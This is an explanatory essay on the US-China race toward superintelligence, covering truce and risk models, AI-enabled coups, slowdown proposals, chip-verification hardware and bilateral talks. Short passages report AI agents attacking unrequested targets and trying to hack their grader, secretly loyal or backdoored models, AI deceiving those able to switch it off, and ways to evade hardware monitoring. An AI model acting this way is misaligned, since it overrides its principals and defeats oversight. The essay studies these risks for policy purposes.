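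The same critics object to Aschenbrenner's use of the Cold War as a model. American power helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but the world also came close to nuclear war by accident. In 1983, Soviet computers showed incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A standoff with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have about a 63% chance of producing one within a century.

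### When the rivals are level

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched a leading American one, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued the opposite in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, on the legal and security website Lawfare. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile lead may want to compete, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race.

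The argument depends on risk aversion. Suppose a state's power is 0 if its rival dominates it, 50 under the present balance and 100 if it dominates its rival. With an even chance of winning, a race gives it an average of 50, the same as a truce. But a state that fears losing more than it values winning will prefer the truce. One way to represent this is to value each outcome at ten times the square root of the state's power, which gives 0 for losing, about 71 for the present balance and 100 for winning. The state would then lose about 71 points of value if its rival came to dominate it, but gain only about 29 if it came to dominate its rival.

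| Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Value of racing | Value of racing with a 10% risk of catastrophe | Value of a truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 71 |
| 75% | 75 | 67.5 | 71 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 71 |

When each state has an even chance of winning, both prefer a truce by a wide margin, even if there is no risk of catastrophe. But a state with a 90% chance of winning prefers to race, and its rival would gladly accept a truce but has little to offer in return. The argument is therefore much weaker if the American lead is as large as Anthropic hopes it will become. It can also fail between equals if both are overconfident. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, both will race unless they account for the risk of catastrophe.

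Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that each step ahead in an AI race is worth more than the last. A system 5% better than its rival might bring a 5% gain, while one 10% better might bring 20%. They reply that the first steps away from a tie are then worth the least, and that the rival can cancel them by investing as much. This is only partly convincing, because a state may invest in small early gains to reach the larger ones. It still has reason to try to pull ahead if it doubts that its rival can keep up.

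Their alternative is a joint laboratory that the United States and China would control equally, with one American and one Chinese chief executive. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of all others, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces, as evidence that rivals can accept inspection. That arrangement broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, which suggests that inspection may not survive a crisis.

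### How advocates of racing can reply

A truce is useless if China does not keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to do so. But advocates of racing do not need certainty, because on the final set of scores above, a state should race if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is less than one third. China's leaders might also think that superintelligence is easy to control. They would then see a prisoner's dilemma where Americans saw a trust dilemma, and would be tempted to cheat even if they trusted Washington completely. *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, used a mathematical model to weigh the benefits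 of moving first against the risks, and suggested that incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

Advocates can also say that a country that stops alone gives up its influence over safety. Its researchers would no longer have the most capable systems to study, and its government would have less to bargain with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may need advanced AI, both as something to study and as a source of help, but argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. Many safety methods also work by warning developers when to stop, which a developer in a race may be unable to do. These are good reasons for both countries to slow down together, but they do not show that one country would make the world safer by stopping while the other carried on.

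The risk estimates are also open to challenge. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such AI might fail to take control, so this is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it was hard to be very confident that power-seeking AI posed a large threat to human survival, or that it posed none. Rendall and colleagues reasonably reply that being hard to picture does not make a danger improbable. But advocates of racing can say the same about a permanent dictatorship, and uncertainty alone does not show which danger is greater.

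The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is and governments may misjudge each other. Faster development would shorten that period, which might make war less likely. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival will be most tempted to attack just before the leader succeeds, a faster race would also bring that moment closer and leave diplomats less time to prepare for it.

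### If superintelligence is easy to control

If engineers learned to make superintelligence reliably do what its owners intend, the worst of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe would disappear, and a race would no longer create danger by leaving too little time for alignment research. The contest would also look more like a prisoner's dilemma, and a truce would need far better inspections than Katzke and Futerman propose.

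The danger of a preventive attack would remain and might grow, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be a more reliable weapon against their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other catastrophes that do not require disobedient AI. The people in control might use it to seize power, rapid change might cause one social breakdown after another, or competition might lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer controlled their own institutions. Laws and treaties could reduce these risks, but they take time to negotiate, and a race would leave less time.

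Goldstein and Salib's argument would be almost unaffected, because in the example above, a risk-averse state with an even chance of winning prefers a truce by 71 to 50 even without any risk of catastrophe. Theft and sabotage could still keep the winner from gaining a decisive advantage, although critics could no longer say that an intelligence explosion would probably leave nobody in control. Two closely matched countries would therefore still have good reason to seek a truce. For a country with a large and secure lead, the case against racing would depend mostly on whether its rival would attack before the leader won, and on what the people who controlled the leader's superintelligence would do with it.

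## The case that the winner's political system may matter little

Some writers doubt that today's political differences would survive superintelligence, though advocates of racing and many of their critics treat an American victory as a victory for democracy. In *Beating China to ASI* (2025), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey assumes that at least one person will fully control the AI and that its effects will be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Before that revolution, democracy was uncommon and mostly limited to elites, and there was little nationalism and hardly any state welfare. An expert of the time would have predicted modern politics poorly, and McCluskey thinks today's experts are similarly ill-placed to predict politics after superintelligence.

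The precedent is a reason for humility, but it doesn't show that starting points are irrelevant. Britain had a powerful parliament before it industrialised and later became a democracy, while Russia went from one autocracy to another. Someone who predicted in 1750 that Britain would be freer than Russia in 1950 would have been right.

### Eight possible futures

McCluskey describes eight ways superintelligence might change politics and asks which country he would rather see build it first.

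| What happens | Whom he prefers |
|---|---|
| One person controls a superintelligence and rules the world | Depends on the leader more than the country |
| A benign AI rules | No clear preference |
| Several projects reach the same level | Neither, since coming first brings no lasting advantage |
| An AI company becomes a kind of world government | The United States, but not by enough to justify a race |
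| Money and manipulation decide elections | China, weakly |
| Elites abandon democracy | The United States, very slightly |
| AI greatly improves government | Probably little difference |
| Governments carry on much as before | The United States, clearly |

He thinks few of the people who might become sole ruler, from Trump and Xi Jinping to the heads of AI companies, would submit to voters if they could suppress any rebellion. But like the utilitarians described earlier, he expects a ruler that secure to be less repressive, and he thinks even slight goodwill might be enough for things to turn out well if the ruler had superhuman advice. He thinks the main danger would be a psychopath, and that leaders vary far more within each country than between the two.

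Deng Xiaoping, one of his examples of a fairly non-psychopathic leader, approved the violent crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989, so leaders don't have to be psychopaths to kill people who threaten their power. Variation within countries also doesn't cancel a difference between their averages. If rulers from either country could score anywhere from 0 to 100, but Americans averaged 55 and Chinese 50, an American ruler would still be the better bet.

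If a benign AI were in charge, the outcome would depend largely on who set its goals and how many beings it cared about. McCluskey thinks Western moral ideas are more universal, which might make a Western AI more likely to care about all sentient creatures. But Western individualism might make an American project less willing to compromise with outsiders. If the AI served only the nation that built it, the case for an American one would be stronger, because the United States naturalises hundreds of thousands of immigrants a year, while China gives citizenship to very few foreigners.

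The third future might come about because progress slows near superintelligence, or because the AI systems persuade their makers that going further is too risky. The fourth is based on Bostrom's proposal to let investors around the world buy shares in the company that builds AGI. McCluskey prefers American rules for this because China mostly keeps foreigners from gaining voting power in its companies, and because his impression is that Chinese courts favour people with connections. He admits that he is an American investor. He finds control by rich Chinese shareholders much less frightening than control by the CCP.

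China's political system does better than America's only if democracy adapts badly to AI. Attack advertisements and foreign manipulation might decide American elections, while China's professional elite would be harder to sway. This assumes that AI manipulates voters more easily than officials. But where one man makes the final decisions, a manipulator might need to deceive only him.

In the more hopeful seventh future, American voters rely on AI for accurate forecasts of what each policy would do. Members of the CCP do the same, and they build a workers' paradise because most of them sincerely believe in one. But accurate forecasts would help self-interested rulers as much as those who want to serve the public, and ordinary Chinese people would still have no way to remove their rulers.

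McCluskey clearly prefers an American victory only if governments stay much as they are, which he considers the least likely of the eight futures. He doesn't give probabilities for the others, and many of his judgments are personal impressions. Overall, he slightly prefers an American victory but thinks that which future comes about matters much more.

### The people who can refuse

The future in which elites abandon democracy has the most research behind it. Soldiers, who can limit a dictator by refusing orders, also protect elected governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces limit what a state can do to its people. A government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both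 checks, and better surveillance might let a state stop protests before they became large enough to matter.

Civil servants can delay an illegal order or leak it, and workers can strike. According to a theory that McCluskey cites, elites gave most people the vote because they feared strikes and revolution. If AI did the work and drones kept order, elites would have less to fear. Wars, competition between parties and changing moral ideas also helped to spread the vote, so democracy might have more support than this argument implies, but its supporters would have less power to defend it.

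Elections alone may not keep a government's goals close to those of its people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats voting as the means of doing so, because a government that strays too far loses office. Those in power can in turn restrict what the people say and do, and AI may help them more than it helps everyone else. An election removes a president only if soldiers and officials stop obeying him when he loses, so a president who commanded machines that obeyed him personally could ignore the result.

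### A coup in the leading country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how this might happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and an established democracy would not be safe from them. Three developments would make a coup easier:

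- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally.
- Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopted.
- A handful of people could have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan a coup.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a plotter might seize an automated army through political subversion, a cyberattack or instructions planted by an insider. Just three companies handled 88% of business use of language models through APIs, according to a figure cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, so a hidden loyalty in one company's models could reach many institutions at once.

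A coup might not need an army at first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines what companies could do with advanced AI systems they use internally but have not released. These companies might acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis comparable to a state's, without the checks that a democracy places on its own agencies. A company could also gain power unintentionally if the government came to depend on its AI for critical decisions.

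Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and successful coups in long-established democracies are very rare. That record is reassuring, but past plotters needed many people to help them. AI might remove that need, so the record is a weaker guide to future coups.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI, and they name the United States. If they are right, a decisive American lead would attract people who wanted to seize it, and could end in a dictatorship with no serious foreign rival left to oppose it.

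Hadshar also worries that a small elite could gradually gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions without a coup, as she told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. One of her proposed remedies is to give several branches of government the best AI. A court or legislature could then examine what the executive was doing with its own systems.

### What racing does to the checks at home

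Such remedies take time and openness, and a race tends to reduce both. A government that fears Chinese spies has good reason to keep its AI project secret and under a single command. The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AGI programme, was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. An AI project with similar secrecy could leave most of Congress and the courts unaware of what the systems could do or whom they obeyed.

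*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that governments and companies already use. The most centralised include the IJOP, a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and Sfera, a face-recognition system in Moscow. The most fragmented is the American company Flock Safety's network of licence-plate readers, which runs as many separate deployments. Centralised systems suit authoritarian uses because fewer institutions can veto or restrict them, and because those in charge can more easily capture oversight bodies. Fragmented systems also carry risks, so dividing AI among several companies would not be enough to protect democracy.

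A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how unsettled the American checks are. In late 2025 and early 2026, the two disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even as the American military used the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) describes the label as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies, and concludes that the United States has no predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state.

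The refusals might in principle come from the AI itself. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out, the constitution does not govern the models that Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense, where this instruction might matter most.

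The same dispute offers some support to those who still expect American institutions to hold. A company openly resisted the military and then sued, calling the label retaliatory and unlawful. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that to the People's Liberation Army, especially after Beijing has spent a decade trying to get commercial technology to its armed forces faster.

### A party afraid of its own AI

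The assumption that somebody will control the AI may be wrong, and if so, an authoritarian government might have an unexpected advantage. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, discussed the CCP's view of AI in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee AGI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but not go all out until it knows what the brakes are. Shih thinks the party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power.

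Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek can already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. Some people have gone further than Shih and concluded that, if the greatest danger is an AI that nobody controls, a party obsessed with keeping power may be quicker to shut it down than an American company with investors to please.

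The evidence for this is thin. Shih infers from what other companies do that DeepSeek has such a team. He suggests it would act if, for example, AI spread material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. But a team that can stop forbidden videos won't necessarily notice a system that produces approved material while hiding its real goals. The party also wants to win the race. Shih expects it to spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek obtain chips, and he says that beating the United States is a very important goal for Xi personally.

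Bad news may also fail to reach the person who could act on it. Shih says no one would dare to disagree openly with Xi. A Chinese engineer who saw warning signs could be punished for going public, and would have to report them privately to superiors, each of whom might fear taking the blame. During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported miraculous harvests to please Mao. McCluskey thinks a superintelligence would have less need to lie to its leaders than those officials did. That may be true of an obedient system, but one with its own goals would have a strong reason to deceive the people who could switch it off.

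An American employee can take a warning to Congress or the press, but the US government may be slow to interfere with a private company. The CCP may be more willing to act but less likely to learn in time that it should. If the AI did obey its owners, the CCP's controls would mainly help the party stay in power.

### How Chinese officials and scholars defend their system

Chinese officials maintain that their country is already a democracy. In *China: Democracy That Works*, a white paper from December 2021, the State Council Information Office described a "whole-process people's democracy" in which the party continually consults citizens about laws and policies. It argued that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, and that democracy should solve the problems they care about. It also criticised systems in which politicians court voters during an election and forget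 them afterwards.

In *Meritocracy Versus Democracy*, a 2012 New York Times article, the Chinese political scientist Zhang Weiwei defended the way China chooses its leaders. He wrote that officials are promoted partly for reducing poverty and creating jobs, and that candidates for the highest posts have usually run provinces first. He thought this made an incompetent leader very unlikely to reach the top. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed ideological blocs that try to stop other countries from developing AI, and Amodei's coalition of democracies would be one.

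Shih gives Zhang's argument some support. He thinks Xi is probably better prepared than current American leaders, because experts talk to China's top leadership all the time. But he also describes officials who rise because they depend on Xi. For example, He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, was promoted after starting what Shih calls the largest property bubble in the world in Tianjin. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a poor leader. China's system has lost some of its protection against poor leaders since Zhang wrote, because the country abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

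The white paper's claim about popular approval is hard to check from outside. The party controls the press and allows no rival to compete for power, so dissatisfied people have few safe ways to say so. Measured results such as income and health offer a better test, but they come from governments that still depend on their people's work.

### How likely American democracy must be to survive

American institutions have some inertia. Congress controls federal spending, the states have their own governments and police, and McCluskey himself thinks the courts have mostly resisted growing corruption in the other two branches. A plotter would have to defeat or bypass all of them. Elections still replace American leaders, so a bad president normally has a limited time to do harm. That protection is weaker if an intelligence explosion takes only months, because the decisive events could be over before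 the next vote.

Power in China is already concentrated in one party, while in the United States that outcome is only a possibility. If concentrated power would be equally bad in either country, an American lead is still better on average as long as American democracy has some chance of surviving it.

To see how much this matters, suppose as before that racing gives a 50% chance of an American lead and a 30% chance of a Chinese one, while ceding gives 0% and 95%. Suppose also that a surviving democracy scores 100, concentrated power in either country scores 60, and catastrophe scores 0. Let *q* be the chance that American democracy survives an American victory.

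- Race: 0.5 × (100*q* + 60(1 − *q*)) + 0.3 × 60 = 48 + 20*q*.
- Cede: 0.95 × 60 = 57.

Racing is better only if *q* is above 45%. If concentrated power scores 10 instead of 60, the threshold falls to about 3%, as it did in the utilitarian calculation. Someone who expects a terrible or stagnant dictatorship can therefore favour racing even if they think American democracy will probably fail, while someone who expects a secure ruler to treat people fairly well would need much more confidence in American institutions to favour it.

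The answer could also depend on how the United States races. With concentrated power again valued at 60, racing through an open project that left democracy a 60% chance of surviving would score 60, slightly better than ceding. If secrecy and central control cut that chance to 40%, racing would score 56 and ceding would be better, even if the United States were just as likely to win.

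## Competing within limits: whether either side would hold back

The United States and China could keep competing but accept limits. They might agree to move more slowly, rule out certain uses of AI (red lines), or halt before building the most dangerous systems. Many who favour this course still want an American lead, but they don't think it justifies an uncontrolled race.

### A slower race

Amodei, a longtime advocate of a democratic lead, moved toward this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer and might outrun people's ability to control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to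 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take more time to make their models safe. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

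Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Trying to solve their safety problems then would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster without the United States losing its lead.

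That last hope is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic unless China slows down too. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and its companies drop to half speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after two years. In that time the American companies make one year of progress at their old speed, so the slowdown has given them one extra year. A different speed would change how long the lead lasts, but the extra time would still equal the original lead. If the lead is only several months, the minimum Anthropic gave in May 2026, the year or two that Amodei wants would more than use it up.

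The arithmetic is too pessimistic if Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, because slowing the American companies would then slow them too. Amodei also wants to lengthen America's lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he repeated his call to keep advanced chips from China, and also asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

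These requests damaged the proposal in China. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out of advanced AI and said that excluding China would itself increase the risk of losing control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in opposing chip controls, but its objection is also reasonable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate in a slowdown designed to keep it behind. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

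Rival company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, however, expressed support, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep America's lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right.

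Others thought Amodei accepted the idea of a race too readily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. Amodei usually answers the first question by pointing to self-improving AI, but he also fears that such AI will escape human control, which makes the second question harder to answer.

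### Agreements between governments

Companies that slow themselves down can't bind their foreign rivals to do the same. Two other proposals from 2026 rely on governments instead: *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention.

Governments may find it easier to agree to limits early on, while nobody knows who will be ahead, but at that stage they are also less likely to believe in the danger. If they wait until AI is plainly building its own successors, the danger will be clearer but the leader will have more to give up. They could negotiate rules early and have them take effect only when AI reaches a certain level of capability, though they would have to agree on how to recognise that level.

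Whether either side would hold back also depends on the kind of limit. A red line, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, requires each side to give up little, but outsiders can hardly check compliance. A common speed limit would do more to prevent loss of control, but it would keep China in second place. China would have little reason to accept that permanently unless it got something in return, such as better chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits. A halt would also keep China behind, but it would at least stop the leader from turning a modest lead into a decisive advantage.

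### Would China race anyway?

None of these proposals can work if China would race regardless of what the United States did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI at the University of Cambridge, found that the narrative of an AI race comes mostly from people and institutions associated with the United States. If Chinese leaders don't see themselves as racing for superintelligence, American officials may be helping to create the race they fear.

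China is ambitious about AI. In 2017, its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In March 2025, it announced a state-backed venture fund that it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $138 billion) for AI and other advanced technologies. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal of AI development. Alibaba was already planning to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on AI and cloud computing.

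But this is evidence of ambition, not of an unconditional commitment to race. American companies also say they want superintelligence, and that doesn't mean Washington could never restrain them. Much of Beijing's policy concerns the use of AI in ordinary industry. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, set out to spread AI through manufacturing, science and public services. China could still pursue that goal under an agreement that banned only superintelligence.

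Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding also has limits. The Chinese government controls public debate, so officials who wanted a race for superintelligence might keep quiet about it. Even if Beijing isn't racing now, it could start if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was close.

In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why the Chinese state hasn't already slowed AI research, given that it readily uses force to suppress possible harms and routinely censors even video games to protect public morals. Its leaders may doubt that anyone could lose control of AI, in which case they might well continue after an American slowdown. They may think they can slow research later, as Victor Shih's account of the party suggests. Or perhaps they fear falling behind the United States and would slow down if they were sure that it would too. Only the last explanation fits a trust dilemma,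 and public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

The claim that China would race anyway is a prediction about what China would do if America verifiably held back, which America has never tried. Chinese officials can make the same claim about the United States and quote the American president to support it. If each government treats the other's present behaviour as proof that it will never stop, both will keep racing even if both would prefer a truce.

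### Chip exports

American policy on chips reflects both suspicion of China and a wish to keep trading with it. China may buy some advanced chips under licence, up to the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

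Chinese companies could also rent better American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Its new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explained. But in a Fox News interview the same week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

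Beijing threatened countermeasures and has strong ones available. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, although this would wreck a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

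Export controls may give more time for safety work, but they also make an agreement harder. They give China a reason to distrust American talk of restraint and to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than a few well-known suppliers. Washington could instead use the controls as a bargaining tool, offering China better chips if they carried equipment to prove how their owners used them.

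### What inspectors would have to find

Researchers are already trying to design such equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, "guarantee" processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor could confirm what the AI chip had done, or stop it from breaking certain rules. It might show, for instance, that a data centre had followed agreed safety rules during training.

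A country could cheat by interfering with the manufacture of these devices, diverting them to a secret data centre, or altering them inside a data centre that inspectors already knew about. It could also avoid them by secretly making powerful chips without the extra processor, or by stockpiling individually legal chips and joining them into a large cluster.

The number of chips a side needs to cheat depends on what it wants to do. Training a powerful model in secret would take a great many, which gives inspectors and spies a good chance of noticing. Making forbidden changes to a finished model might take only a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the monitored system might take only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

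Each side would first have to trust the equipment. That is difficult because a designer can hide a weakness in it, as some people suspect America's National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor and put both on every chip. The device would lock if their outputs didn't match. The enclosures could also be nested, each made by a different bloc. With these measures, security might add, say, 10% to the price of a chip instead of 5%, which is small compared with the harm from an uncontrolled race.

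Representatives of each bloc would also monitor the factories on site. Independent laboratories would test the processors, and customers would receive devices at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies looked for secret ones.

Testers would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 and a cheat had slipped in *n* bad ones, the chance of picking at least one bad device would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance is 63% for 1,000 bad devices and 95% for 3,000, but only about 10% for 100 and 0.1% for a single device. These figures assume that testers would recognise a bad device. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against large secret training projects but nearly useless against the theft of a finished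 model.

Katzke and Futerman were right that satellites can find today's largest data centres, but no one can tell from a building's location what its chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie think engineers could expand a basic version of their system fairly quickly, but that a very reliable one would take longer. Governments that might want an agreement in a few years would therefore need to start work on the hardware well before deciding to sign one.

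### When cheating pays

Inspections only have to make cheating a worse bet than keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie's model of whether such an agreement would be stable uses four quantities: the value of cooperating (*C*), the value of winning (*V*), the chance of catastrophe if the agreement breaks down (*d*), and the chance that the first state to defect wins (*p*). In a simple version that scores both defeat and catastrophe at 0, defection pays when

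*p* × (1 − *d*) × *V* > *C*.

Suppose that cooperation is worth 60, winning is worth 100 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A side then gains by defecting first if it would have more than a 75% chance of winning. With a 90% chance, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, compared with 60 for cooperating, so the agreement fails.

Verification can save the agreement by detecting cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a side that cheats still has a 90% chance of winning if it isn't caught, but only a 50% chance if it is caught early, because its rival starts racing too. The table shows what cheating is worth with no inspections and with the two detection rates from the sampling example. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 in every case.

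| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating if catastrophe is 20% likely | Value of cheating if catastrophe is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 85.5 |
| 63% | 51.8 | 61.6 |
| 95% | 41.6 | 49.4 |

A 63% chance of detection is enough to deter a government from cheating if it thinks catastrophe is 20% likely, but not quite enough if it thinks the risk is 5%. The same inspections might therefore restrain one country and not the other. Persuading a rival that superintelligence is dangerous can strengthen an agreement as much as improving inspections.

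Fear can also break an agreement that neither side wants to leave. In the middle row with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats can expect about 28 points, because it still has some chance of catching up and winning. A state that thinks its rival is more than about 26% likely to cheat first does better by cheating at once. Good inspections help by reassuring honest governments as well as deterring dishonest ones.

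The two countries may also value cooperation differently. China might give an agreement that left it in second place a score of 45 instead of 60, and would then need stronger inspections or better terms. But a country that is behind also has less chance of winning by cheating. Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences, such as sanctions, a resumed race or, as some strategists propose, sabotage of the cheat's data centres. The model also assumes a single choice between keeping an agreement and breaking it, whereas a real government could cheat a little at a time to see whether anyone objected.

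### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks are still far from such inspections. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round of the AI dialogue in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved later that month could be useful if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, and the first country's government needed to show quickly that it had not ordered the attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might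 be close to the most that relations would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a broader but vaguer promise. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

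Even so, the promise would go further than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules for AI (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*), though he rejected "globalist regulation" during the same trip.

The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Three days before that round, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent has suggested, would not slow either country down, but the two governments will need a common way to measure dangerous capabilities before they can agree on where to stop.

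## How much political systems differ in the welfare they deliver

A race is worth its dangers only if it matters enough who wins. Nobody can observe the welfare difference between a future American lead and a future Chinese one, but democracies and dictatorships have long records of how they treat people. Democracies have probably raised incomes somewhat more and have avoided the worst disasters at home, though their record abroad is much less reassuring.

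### Average lives and worst cases

Political systems can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by the average life under them, the worst things they do, rights that matter for their own sake, or their effects on people abroad. In an invented example, ten democracies each score 60 for welfare, while nine dictatorships score 70 and a tenth scores 0. The dictatorships have the higher average, 63, but the worst of them is far worse than any democracy. If having a say in government is worth 5 points in itself, the democracies rise to 65 and overtake the dictatorships. If each democracy also does 6 points of harm abroad, they fall to 59, below the dictatorships again.

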